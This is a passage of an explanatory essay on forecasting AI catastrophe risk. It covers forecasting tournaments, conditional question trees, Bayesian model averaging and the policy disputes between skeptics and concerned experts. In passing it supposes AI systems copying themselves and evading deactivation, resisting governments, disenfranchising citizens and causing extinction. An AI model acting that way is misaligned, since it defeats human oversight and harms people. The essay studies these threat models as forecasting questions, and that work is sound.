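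The rows of the table don't have to be consistent. A single person's overall risk must lie between their risk if the answer is yes and their risk if it is no. On a question about China and Taiwan, the concerned group's medians were 22% after a "yes" and 10% after a "no", but its median overall forecast was 25%. No probability of a "yes" could produce 25% from those two numbers. As with the superforecasters' answers to Carlsmith's steps, the three medians can come from three different people, each of whom is consistent.

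| | Chance of yes | Risk if yes | Risk if no | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 90% | 30% | 10% | 28% |
| Second person | 10% | 10% | 30% | 28% |
| Third person | 50% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Median | 50% | 10% | 10% | 28% |

Conditional forecasts can also be unstable. The participants answered two versions of a question about "warning shots", in which AI systems kill large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. In the ten-minute version, the concerned group's median risk if the warning shots happened was 37%. In the one-hour version it was 17%, lower than the 23% they gave if no such disaster happened. Differences in wording, or in who answered, may explain some of this. The two answers also fit the two sides of the argument between Carlsmith and Soares, since a warning shot is evidence that AI is dangerous but may also frighten people into controlling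 it.

Like many of the arrows in MTAIR's graph, most of these answers seem to reflect both what an event would cause and what it would be evidence of, so nobody should read them as policy advice. For example, strict AI laws might worry someone who assumes that something alarming prompted them, even if she thinks the laws would help.

### How much of the gap can one question close?

Participants in both camps might learn a lot from the answer to a question and still disagree as much as before. The researchers therefore also measured each question's "value of discrimination", which is how much closer two people should expect their views to be once they know the answer. They calculated it for all 121 pairs of one skeptic and one concerned participant. The METR question, counting both of its versions, ranked first for 49 pairs, while the next best question ranked first for only seven.

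Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the result with the pair in the middle of the ranking, a skeptic they call Blake and a concerned participant they call Yael.

| | Chance of yes | Risk now | Risk if yes | Risk if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake | 15% | 0.2% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Gap in percentage points | | 22.7 | 30.3 | 19.2 |

A "yes" would push the two further apart, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. A "no" would bring them closer. To find the expected gap, the researchers need one probability of a "yes" for both people, so they take the geometric mean of the two odds, which gives 22.2%. The expected gap is then 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 = 21.7 points, about one point less than today. (They report 21.48 points. That is roughly what one gets by reducing the original gap by 5.35%, their result on the logarithmic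 scale.)

Even this small narrowing depends on a probability of a "yes" that neither Yael nor Blake holds. With Yael's 31.5%, the expected gap is 22.7 points, exactly what it is now. With Blake's 15%, it is 20.9 points. Yael can't expect her own forecast to fall, for the same reason that Alice can't, so she doesn't expect the test to bring their forecasts closer. Blake does, because he thinks she is overestimating the chance of a "yes".

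In general, if two people agree on how likely an event is, and the same one will be more worried whether or not it happens, they can't expect the answer to narrow the gap between them in percentage points. Learning the answer narrows the gap on average only if they disagree about how likely the event is. Since the two groups in the tournament often agreed about the short term, no single question about the years to 2030 was likely to close much of their gap about 2100.

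Some questions would widen the gap between the camps. One is whether the alignment researchers will halve their estimates. The middle pair for this question is Riley, who puts the risk of catastrophe at 30%, and Claire, who puts it at 0.0000001%. Riley would fall to 15% after a "yes" and rise to 33.8% after a "no", while Claire wouldn't move. Both think a "no" is more likely, and the researchers expect the gap to grow by about a tenth.

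The camps can agree on what to watch for but disagree about what it would mean. Some concerned participants would be less worried if METR found that AI could copy itself and evade deactivation, because the finding would show that the tests work and might lead governments to act. One skeptic pointed out that a system might barely have these abilities, or might have them and not use them. The researchers suggest that people picture different events when they answer the same question. Someone who already thinks AI is dangerous imagines a system resisting a powerful government, while a skeptic imagines a result that only technically counts.

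Participants disagreed most about what very fast economic growth would mean, which they defined as world output growing by more than 15% in some year before 2070. The concerned group's median probability for such growth was 43% and the skeptics' was 2%, and every skeptic gave a lower probability than every concerned participant. But of all 22 participants, ten would be more worried if it happened, eight would be less worried and four wouldn't change their forecasts. Some thought it would show that people can control very powerful AI, while others thought it would show that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous. Everyone could look up the growth figure, but they would need to share more of a model to agree on what it implied.

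### The next thousand years

The camps' forecasts were much closer when the researchers, at a participant's suggestion, asked about a longer period and a wider range of disasters. These included extinction from AI, the loss of half the population, and a fall in average well-being below 4 out of 10. The table shows each camp's median probability of one of these outcomes in each period.

| | Concerned | Skeptics |
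|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

The researchers subtract the bottom row from 100% and conclude that the concerned group gives a 40% chance of a bad outcome within a thousand years and the skeptics 30%. But the medians again don't add up to exactly 100%. The skeptics' answers for the three periods total 39.6%, almost the same as the concerned group's 39%. On either calculation, much of the disagreement is about when a bad outcome might happen.

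The two groups disagree about more than timing. The concerned group gave a median probability of 32% that more than 60% of humanity would die within a five-year period before 2100, while the skeptics gave 1%. For an AI intentionally causing extinction by 2100, the medians were 12% and 0.02%. Yet the skeptics gave a slightly higher probability than the concerned group, 4% against 2%, that human misuse of AI would cause a collapse in well-being by 2100. A skeptic about extinction can therefore be fairly worried about the sort of future that Kasirzadeh describes.

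Both camps also expected powerful AI, defined as AI that outperforms humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The skeptics gave a 90% chance that it would exist by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. But the concerned group's median forecast for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450. The skeptics argued that the last few per cent of tasks could take a very long time, that robots would lag behind software, and that people might choose not to deploy such systems or find them too expensive. Narayanan and Kapoor, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, make similar arguments. A model that starts with the probability that advanced AI will exist, as Carlsmith's does, would show the two camps agreeing at that step but would not capture the gap of about 400 years between their forecasts for when AI replaces humans as the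 main force.

Rosenberg and colleagues think the remaining differences go beyond AI. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for others. The concerned group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. One reader objected that this greater trust isn't a difference in worldview unless it extends to other subjects. Another suggested that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to rely on theory, since there can't be a historical example. A third replied that when a long argument fails to persuade people with excellent forecasting records, that is a strong reason to doubt it.

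### Better questions from interviews

The collaboration's questions may have been poor. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried to find better ones by interviewing 21 experts, most of whom worked on AI risk, and three superforecasters. In an hour-long interview, each person gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named an event with at least a 10% chance of happening that would change that probability. The interviewer then asked them to suppose the event had happened and name another, further in the future. The result is a conditional tree, a simple Bayesian network that branches on whether each event happens. The links between events need not be causal. People learned the method in about ten minutes, and the researchers offered $1,000 for the best questions.

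The interviews produced 75 questions. Eight skeptical superforecasters from the adversarial collaboration carefully forecast thirteen of them and ten of the most popular AI questions on the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews were nine times as informative on average (p = 0.025). Nine of the thirteen were more informative than any of the ten popular ones. The best one, on whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and meet an ineffectual response, got 6.3% of the maximum possible score for informativeness, compared with 0.28% for the best popular question.

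The comparison somewhat favors the interview method. People on forecasting sites choose questions that interest them, and the sites aren't trying to find signs of extinction. The researchers also chose most of the thirteen interview questions from the full 75 partly using quick forecasts by the same eight people, but chose the ten site questions mainly for their popularity. This selection may not have helped much, since the quick forecasts predicted the careful ones poorly, and the researchers dropped the best question at that stage and later restored it. The interviews did change the subject matter, with a fifth of their questions about concrete harms from AI, compared with 7% on the sites.

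The top-ranked question for 2030, for both superforecasters and experts, concerns what the researchers call administrative disempowerment. The answer would be yes if, for example, AI systems in some country kept at least 5% of voting-age citizens from voting in a national election, or froze the assets of 1% of the population for over a year. This is closer to Dora's worry about delegation than to a machine escaping its makers. A "yes" would multiply the superforecasters' estimate of extinction risk by about 13 and the experts' by 1.9. But one strongly held opinion helped raise the question's score, and only four to six experts answered each question.

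McCaslin and colleagues drew the experts' tree by multiplying the group's average risk, about 17%, by the average factor for each answer. The average factor for a "yes" is 1.9, so that branch shows a risk of about 17% × 1.9 = 32%. Even if every expert's forecasts are consistent, the branch risks, weighted by the probability of each answer, may not average to 17%.

| | Chance of yes | Risk now | Risk if yes | Risk if no |
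|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 50% | 30% | 36% (1.2 times) | 24% (0.8 times) |
| Second expert | 10% | 2% | 11% (5.5 times) | 1% (0.5 times) |
| Group's tree | 30% | 16% | 53.6% (3.35 times) | 10.4% (0.65 times) |

Averaging the branches of the group's tree gives 0.3 × 53.6% + 0.7 × 10.4% = 23.4%, though the experts' average risk is 16%. The second expert's large factor came from a tiny starting figure, but the method applies it to a much bigger one. McCaslin and colleagues warn that the probabilities in their diagram don't reproduce the values they report for the questions. They calculated those values for each person separately and then averaged them, which is safer.

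The values of several questions can't be added up either, because their answers can give some of the same information. For example, AI is more likely to write better AI in a world in which METR finds dangerous abilities. The adversarial collaboration didn't collect forecasts that depended on several answers at once. In the trees study, the superforecasters gave forecasts for all sixteen combinations of answers to four questions, but that is laborious. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a public series, lets many more people forecast ten questions from the study, one at a time.

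### Forecasting on each other's trees

Giving both camps the same list of questions still assumes that each question means something to both. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* objects that people who disagree often think with different "primitives", the basic concepts they use to understand a subject. In its example, Arjun thinks about how competent institutions are in general, so he sees questions about how governments handle two crises as nearly the same. Bernice thinks about each crisis separately and needs both answers. A common list would either ask Arjun nearly the same question twice or omit one that Bernice needs.

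The post proposes that each person build a tree from their own concepts and then put probabilities on the other's. Suppose Ada and Dora try this. The answer to Ada's question about misaligned systems would not change Dora's estimate. Dora is more worried than Ada, but she puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% whether or not anyone deploys such systems. Ada then forecasts on Dora's tree, which asks about delegation, something she had never considered. She gives a 50% chance that people delegate most decisions to AI, with a 10% risk of catastrophe if they do and 6% if they don't. Her answers imply a total risk of 8%, up from her earlier 6%.

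The post treats that as information, whereas many surveys would treat it as a mistake and ask her to correct it. If a question changes someone's overall forecast while she is thinking about it, she has noticed something she had left out. Treating the change as information would help the analyst separate people who have rejected an idea from people who have never considered it, as Friedenberg and Halpern recommend. The analyst also doesn't have to invent beliefs for Felix.

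When the camps swap trees, Ada's 8% depends on how well she understands what Dora means by delegation, so definitions are still a problem, although Ada can now ask Dora. Swapping also takes a lot of time from people who may not think the other tree is worth it. The method has had little testing. In a very small trial at a 2023 forecasting conference, half the people in one session wrote questions that might help predict the share of marriages that will be same-sex in 2050. The other half judged these questions alongside some from a specially trained language model, and on average found the model's questions more informative. The trial was on a different subject and didn't involve two camps forecasting on each other's trees.

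### What early answers can settle

The tournament's short-term questions test the forecasters earlier. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a secondary source, a follow-up in September 2025 showed that both groups had badly underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters had given an average probability of only 9.7% to benchmark results that AI went on to achieve. That figure covers only results that happened, so it can't measure their accuracy by itself. If someone gives 10% to each of a hundred events and ten of them occur, her forecasts are well calibrated, but they would look poor if we counted only those ten.

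Even very inaccurate benchmark forecasts don't show that the superforecasters are wrong about extinction. In the adversarial collaboration, the median skeptic put the risk at 0.12% if AI solved novel mathematical problems and 0.1% if it didn't. These skeptics had said in advance that this kind of progress would hardly affect their forecasts, so they could be very surprised by it and still consistently keep their forecasts about the same. And if both groups made the same mistake, it gives little reason to trust one group over the other.

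Still, a run of such surprises should probably matter more than the answers to single questions suggest. The skeptics' figures for this century are low partly because they expect AI to take centuries to overtake humanity, and people who have repeatedly expected AI to progress more slowly than it did have some reason to doubt that schedule. If a skeptic with the median answers moved the bad outcomes she expects between 2100 and 2200 into this century, her probability of one before 2100 would rise from 7.6% to 19.6%. None of the 2030 questions would have moved the median skeptic nearly that far, perhaps because each covered one event rather than the whole schedule.

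The Forecasting Research Institute leaves open how far a camp that proves right about 2030 should be trusted about 2100. The answer to "will this happen by 2030?" can become yes on any day, but it can't become no until the deadline passes. The cruxes settled before then will therefore mostly be events that did happen, so an early count favours whichever camp thought them likelier. On the METR question, a "no" would bring Blake and Yael closer together, but an early answer could only be a "yes", which would leave them 30.3 points apart instead of 22.7.

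## Should decisions rest on several separate models?

Governments have to make AI policy long before anyone can check a forecast for 2100. They could wait for a single agreed model, or keep several and consider what each implies for each decision. Jackson and colleagues favour keeping several. Their September 2026 paper draws on a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and AI governance. It reports an emerging consensus that the field should expect to need many models, and calls this "a feature rather than a problem to be solved".

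The paper is mainly about misuse, such as using AI to carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. It covers only part of the danger of losing control of AI and mostly leaves out worries like Dora's about delegation. Nobody at the workshop was trying to reconcile Carlsmith with his skeptics.

Different decisions need different models, which is one reason to have several. A regulator checking whether a system has crossed a risk limit needs a model that gives clear answers near that limit. Someone choosing between safeguards needs a model with accurate causal links, even if its total risk estimate is wrong. The two uses also need different evidence. Most current models cover only some of the ways things could go wrong, so their totals are closer to lower bounds. A model that covers three kinds of cyberattack and estimates a 2% risk may be enough to compare defences against those attacks,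 but it can't show that the total risk is below a 5% limit.

The other reason for using several models is that nobody knows which structure is right. If models with different assumptions give similar estimates, we can be more confident in them. If the estimates diverge, the modellers can find out which assumptions are responsible.

### How weather forecasters weight their models

Jackson and colleagues compare this approach to Bayesian model averaging, which combines the forecasts of several models and gives more weight to those that have proved most useful. *Using Bayesian Model Averaging to Calibrate Forecast Ensembles* (Raftery, Gneiting and colleagues, 2005) applied it to two-day temperature forecasts for the Pacific Northwest. It used five forecasts for each day, all from the same weather program but with different estimates of the starting conditions. The five were too similar. The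 measured temperature fell between the highest and the lowest only 29% of the time, compared with about 67% if they had been a fair sample of what might happen.

Raftery and colleagues first corrected each forecast for its past errors. They then drew a bell curve around each corrected forecast to represent how far off it might be, and gave each curve a weight, the probability that this forecast was the best of the five. The combined forecast is the weighted sum of the curves:

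p(y) = w₁g₁(y) + w₂g₂(y) + w₃g₃(y) + w₄g₄(y) + w₅g₅(y).

Here y is the temperature, g₁ is the curve around one forecast, and w₁ is its weight.

The weights come from about 25 days of earlier forecasts and the temperatures that followed. A computer starts with a guess at the weights. For each past measurement, it calculates the probability that each forecast was the best one, given the forecast's current weight and how close it came. Each forecast's average probability over all the measurements becomes its new weight, and the computer repeats the process until the weights stop changing.

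The table shows the result for Packwood, Washington, in June 2000. The US National Centers for Environmental Prediction (NCEP) supplied three of the five sets of starting conditions.

| Source of starting conditions | Corrected forecast | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| NCEP (AVN) | 12.1°C | 0.38 |
| NCEP (ETA) | 18.1°C | 0.27 |
| NCEP (NGM) | 19.3°C | 0.03 |
| Canadian Meteorological Centre | 17.7°C | 0.24 |
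| US Navy | 12.4°C | 0.08 |

The weighted average is 15.3°C, which is not close to any of the five forecasts. The full curve is more informative because it has two peaks, one for each cluster of forecasts. The measured temperature was 19.5°C, higher than all five forecasts but inside the combined forecast's 90% probability range. Over the whole test, these ranges contained the measured temperature 90% of the time, and the weighted average had an average error 8% smaller than the best single forecast's.

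The NGM forecast came closest at Packwood but had the lowest weight. Although it had been the third most accurate over the previous weeks, it was so similar to the ETA forecast (correlation 0.98) that it added almost no information. Likewise, if five teams all borrow Carlsmith's steps for their AI catastrophe models, their agreement provides little more evidence than one team's estimate.

There is far less evidence for weighting AI catastrophe models than for weighting weather models. Raftery and colleagues could check their forecasts against temperatures measured daily at many places. Nobody has observed an AI catastrophe, and years without one provide very little evidence about which model is right. Suppose one model gives a 20% risk between 2026 and 2100, another gives 0.12%, and both treat every year as equally dangerous. If they start with equal weights, ten years without a catastrophe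 would lower the first model's weight only from 50% to 49.3%. A catastrophe would change the weights far more, but too late for them to be useful.

The five weather forecasts also predicted the same quantity, whereas Carlsmith's and Kasirzadeh's models describe different kinds of catastrophe, and both could be right. Treating one as "the best" would be a mistake even with plenty of data.

For now, any weights given to AI catastrophe models are a matter of judgement. Decision-makers could give more weight to models that correctly predict earlier events, though a model's supporters can be wrong about benchmarks without being wrong about extinction.

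### Checking a model in parts

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can validate these models against the outcomes they are meant to help prevent. They suggest testing the models' parts instead. In an uplift study, for example, researchers give some novices access to an AI system and measure how much better they do at a hacking challenge than novices without it. The modellers can then compare the result with their estimate for that step.

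They also suggest checks that need no new data. A sensitivity analysis changes one input at a time to see how much the result changes. Ada's model gives a 6% risk, based partly on a 50% chance of a race between developers and a 20% chance of catastrophe if someone deploys misaligned systems. Raising the chance of a race from 50% to 70% increases her total to only 6.8%. Raising the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 28%, the same proportional increase, brings the total to 8.4%, so an error in that estimate would affect the result more. Another check is whether the most important variables stay the same when different experts supply the inputs.

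Modellers should also keep a list of their assumptions, with the evidence for each, and revisit them when something relevant happens, such as the release of a much more capable AI system.

These methods suit misuse better than loss of control. An experiment can measure how much an AI system helps a novice hacker, but not how often deploying misaligned systems ends in catastrophe. Ada's total depends most on the number that is hardest to test. A model can also pass every internal check and still be wrong, for example because all the experts overlooked the same route to disaster.

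### Agreeing on what to do

Jackson and colleagues suggest that agreement among models on how to rank interventions may matter more for decisions than the accuracy of the models' figures. A shared ranking would be enough for a government that has already set a budget and only needs to decide what to fund first.

Agreement between models on which policy removes more risk isn't enough for deciding whether to spend the money at all. Suppose policy A removes twice as much risk as policy B in both a concerned model and a skeptical one, but the concerned model's estimates are a hundred times larger. Suppose also that people consider A's cost as bad as half a percentage point of risk, and B's as bad as a tenth of a point.

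| | Risk removed, concerned model | Risk removed, skeptical model | Cost | Net benefit, concerned model | Net benefit, skeptical model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 4 points | 0.04 points | 0.5 points | 3.5 points | −0.46 points |
| Policy B | 2 points | 0.02 points | 0.1 points | 1.9 points | −0.08 points |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The same policy removes more risk in each model. Once we include costs, however, the ranking in the concerned model is A, then B, then doing nothing, and the skeptical model reverses that order. Agreement about which policy removes more risk is therefore most useful when the policies are cheap or cost about the same.

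Models can also disagree about whether a policy helps or does harm. Kapoor and Narayanan's May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute is about one such conflict, between nonproliferation and resilience. Nonproliferation means keeping most people from getting dangerous AI capabilities by restricting what companies can release. They note that enforcing it for nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and was feasible partly because bombs require enriched uranium. AI has no comparable bottleneck, because the main techniques are well known and open-weight models, which anyone can download, are only months behind the best closed ones. Governments would need to license new models and restrict open ones, and a single breakthrough that made training cheaper could still defeat the policy.

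Kapoor and Narayanan would rather invest in resilience. Governments could reward people who report software flaws, use AI to find weaknesses in the defences of schools and hospitals, and screen orders for synthetic biology more carefully. These measures would help wherever an attack came from. Kapoor and Narayanan don't reject every restriction. They consider export controls on chips a modest measure, and they think testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. But they argued in their original essay that drastic measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI is a normal technology.

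The concerned camp's answer depends on how fast AI improves. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* is a joint article by members of both camps. In it, the *AI 2027* side expects progress to speed up rapidly around the time AI systems automate AI research. The AI Futures Project puts this two to ten years away and expects a profound jump in capabilities. If so, a delay of a few months could be extremely valuable, because the most advanced systems might improve more in those months than they had in years. Better defences for hospitals would still help against criminals, but might do little against a system far more capable than their defenders.

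| Policy | If AI is a normal technology | If AI will soon automate AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency rules, outside audits and legal protection for safety researchers | Helps, because regulators and defenders learn about problems sooner | Helps, because people may discover a dangerous system before its release |
| Strict limits on who can release or use the most capable models | Harms, because governments gain sweeping powers and the public loses useful tools, all for a few months' delay | Helps, because the delay comes when it matters most |

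A government can adopt the policies in the top row without choosing between the two models. Kapoor and Narayanan list them as areas of agreement, and Jackson and colleagues also recommend independent evaluation and legal protection for people who disclose risks in good faith. But the agreement may end the first time an audit finds something alarming. Someone would then have to decide whether to block the system's release, which brings back the disagreement in the bottom row.

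### Should governments use the probabilities at all?

Narayanan and Kapoor would object to the concerned model's numbers before its policies. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, they argue that a forecaster has only three ways to persuade a skeptic, and that none of them works for AI existential risk.

The forecaster could extrapolate from similar past events, as car insurers do, but nothing in the past resembles extinction caused by AI. She could derive the risk from a theory. This works for asteroids, because astronomers can estimate how often large ones hit the Earth from how often small ones do, and physics shows how large an impact would cause a global catastrophe. There is no such theory of AI progress or of how governments will respond to it. That leaves her own judgement, and such judgements vary widely.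 In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of AI experts gave at least a 12% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and a quarter of superforecasters gave less than 0.12%.

They think a good record on other questions reveals little about how well someone judges very small risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never goes below 1%. They calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts under a common scoring rule to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would score higher. That figure assumes the two forecast different events, so luck can obscure the difference in their skill. If they forecast the same events, around 100,000 should be enough, and only about 1,000 of these would have a true probability below 1%. Even this is far more than anyone could collect for risks like extinction, so their conclusion still holds.

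They also think a government needs to justify its restrictions to the people those restrictions burden, and that a guess is not enough to do so. They recommend policies that suit a wide range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They don't object to forecasts of benchmark results or economic effects, which people can check.

Aryeh Englander, one of MTAIR's leaders, replied in a comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil. He was willing to accept that the forecasts are unreliable, but said this uncertainty "cuts both ways". If nobody can estimate the risk, they can't be confident in their claim that restricting AI would increase it. He thought policies should also help if the risk is high. In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), Molly Hickman, who works at Metaculus, argues more generally that probabilities can be useful for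 policy even when the events are rare or unique.

Englander's reply shows that the recommended test is asymmetric, because it requires a policy to do some good even if the skeptics are right that the risk is negligible, but doesn't require it to be adequate if the concerned camp is right. Narayanan and Kapoor defend this by putting the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom. That is a reasonable political principle, but it isn't evidence that the risk is low.

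Another reader of AI as Normal Technology raised a problem that applies to low forecasts as well as high ones. If we were certain to deflect any large asteroid, the chance of extinction from an impact would be close to zero, but we would still need to deflect the asteroid. Similarly, a forecaster may give AI a low risk because she expects people to take precautions. The reader doubted that anyone could define what the risk would be without precautions, since companies make their systems more controllable as part of making a good product. A policymaker can avoid this difficulty by asking each camp for two forecasts, one with a particular policy and one without it.

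### Asking for the total or for the steps

An expert's direct estimate can also serve as one of the separate models. In 2026, a critic and a team that models cyber risks from AI argued online about whether such estimates are better than a detailed model's. The team asks experts narrow questions, such as how likely a certain kind of attacker is to succeed with a certain technique against a certain target, with help from an AI system that can solve test problems of a stated difficulty. It then calculates the total damage from their answers. The critic would instead show the experts everything known about the AI system and ask them to estimate the annual damage.

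He thought a detailed model could easily leave out the most important considerations. Suppose 100 groups each attempt ten attacks a year, 5% of the attacks succeed, and each success does $1 million of damage. The total is $50 million. If the profits attract another 100 groups, the total rises to $100 million. If instead the victims improve their defences and halve the success rate, it falls to $25 million. Experts estimating the total might allow for these reactions even if the model omits them.

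The team replied that experts find narrow questions easier and agree on them more readily. It cited older research in which breaking a question down improved people's estimates, but admitted that the findings might not apply here and that combining the answers could undo any gain from the narrow questions. Its main defence was that a detailed model shows where the risk comes from, so people can decide which safeguards to improve. It also worried that experts asked only for the total would imagine very different scenarios.

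The critic disputed that easier agreement was an advantage. If experts agree on all the narrow questions but still disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the answers fit together, and the team's model hides that disagreement by using a structure the team chose. Cleo has a similar problem when a survey uses Ada's graph. The team conceded that its model treats its inputs as independent. Modelling the connections would require more estimates, and their number grows quickly. Jackson and colleagues point out that five inputs form ten pairs, but ten form 45.

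Neither side had tested which method is more accurate. For cyberattacks, researchers could randomly assign experts to one method or the other and compare their estimates with the following year's damage, although records of that damage are poor. They couldn't run this test for an AI catastrophe, so it makes sense to ask experts for both the steps and the total. When the two differ, as they did for Kokotajlo, the expert can say whether the steps omit something or the total was careless.

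### The price of keeping models apart

Separate models make it harder to enforce a limit on risk. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, outline a system in which developers model the risks, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with a limit set in advance. Suppose the limit is 0.1%, and two reputable models put the risk from a new system at 0.02% and 2%. If the developer can choose the model, it can pick the one that gives 0.02%, and the limit has no effect. If the system has to pass every model, one very pessimistic team can block every system. If regulators average the results, they first have to agree on the weights.

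Jackson and colleagues accept that models used to enforce a limit will probably need to be simpler and more repeatable than models used to explore the risks. A regulator could designate one model for enforcement and use the others to check it for errors. Touzet and colleagues also recommend rules that don't depend on a probability. All five industries they examined, including nuclear power and aviation, combine estimates of risk with firm guarantees against certain events. But such guarantees are hard to give for today's AI systems, because even their developers can't fully explain how the systems work.

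Someone also has to summarise the models for governments, and the workshop discussed a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which draws on many independently developed models. Jackson and colleagues warn that the panel's need for consensus has left it open to pressure from governments that prefer low estimates. AI companies would have similar reasons to play down the risks of their products.

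When the models conflict, a summary of their results can't settle the decision, which also depends on how much weight each model gets. Suppose strict limits on releasing AI models would lower the risk of catastrophe by 4 percentage points if AI will soon automate AI research, but raise it by half a point if AI is a normal technology. The limits lower the average risk only if the weight on rapid automation is more than 0.5 / 4.5, or about 11%. A minister who puts that weight at 5% should reject the limits, and one who puts it at 30% should adopt them, even if both accept every number in the two models.
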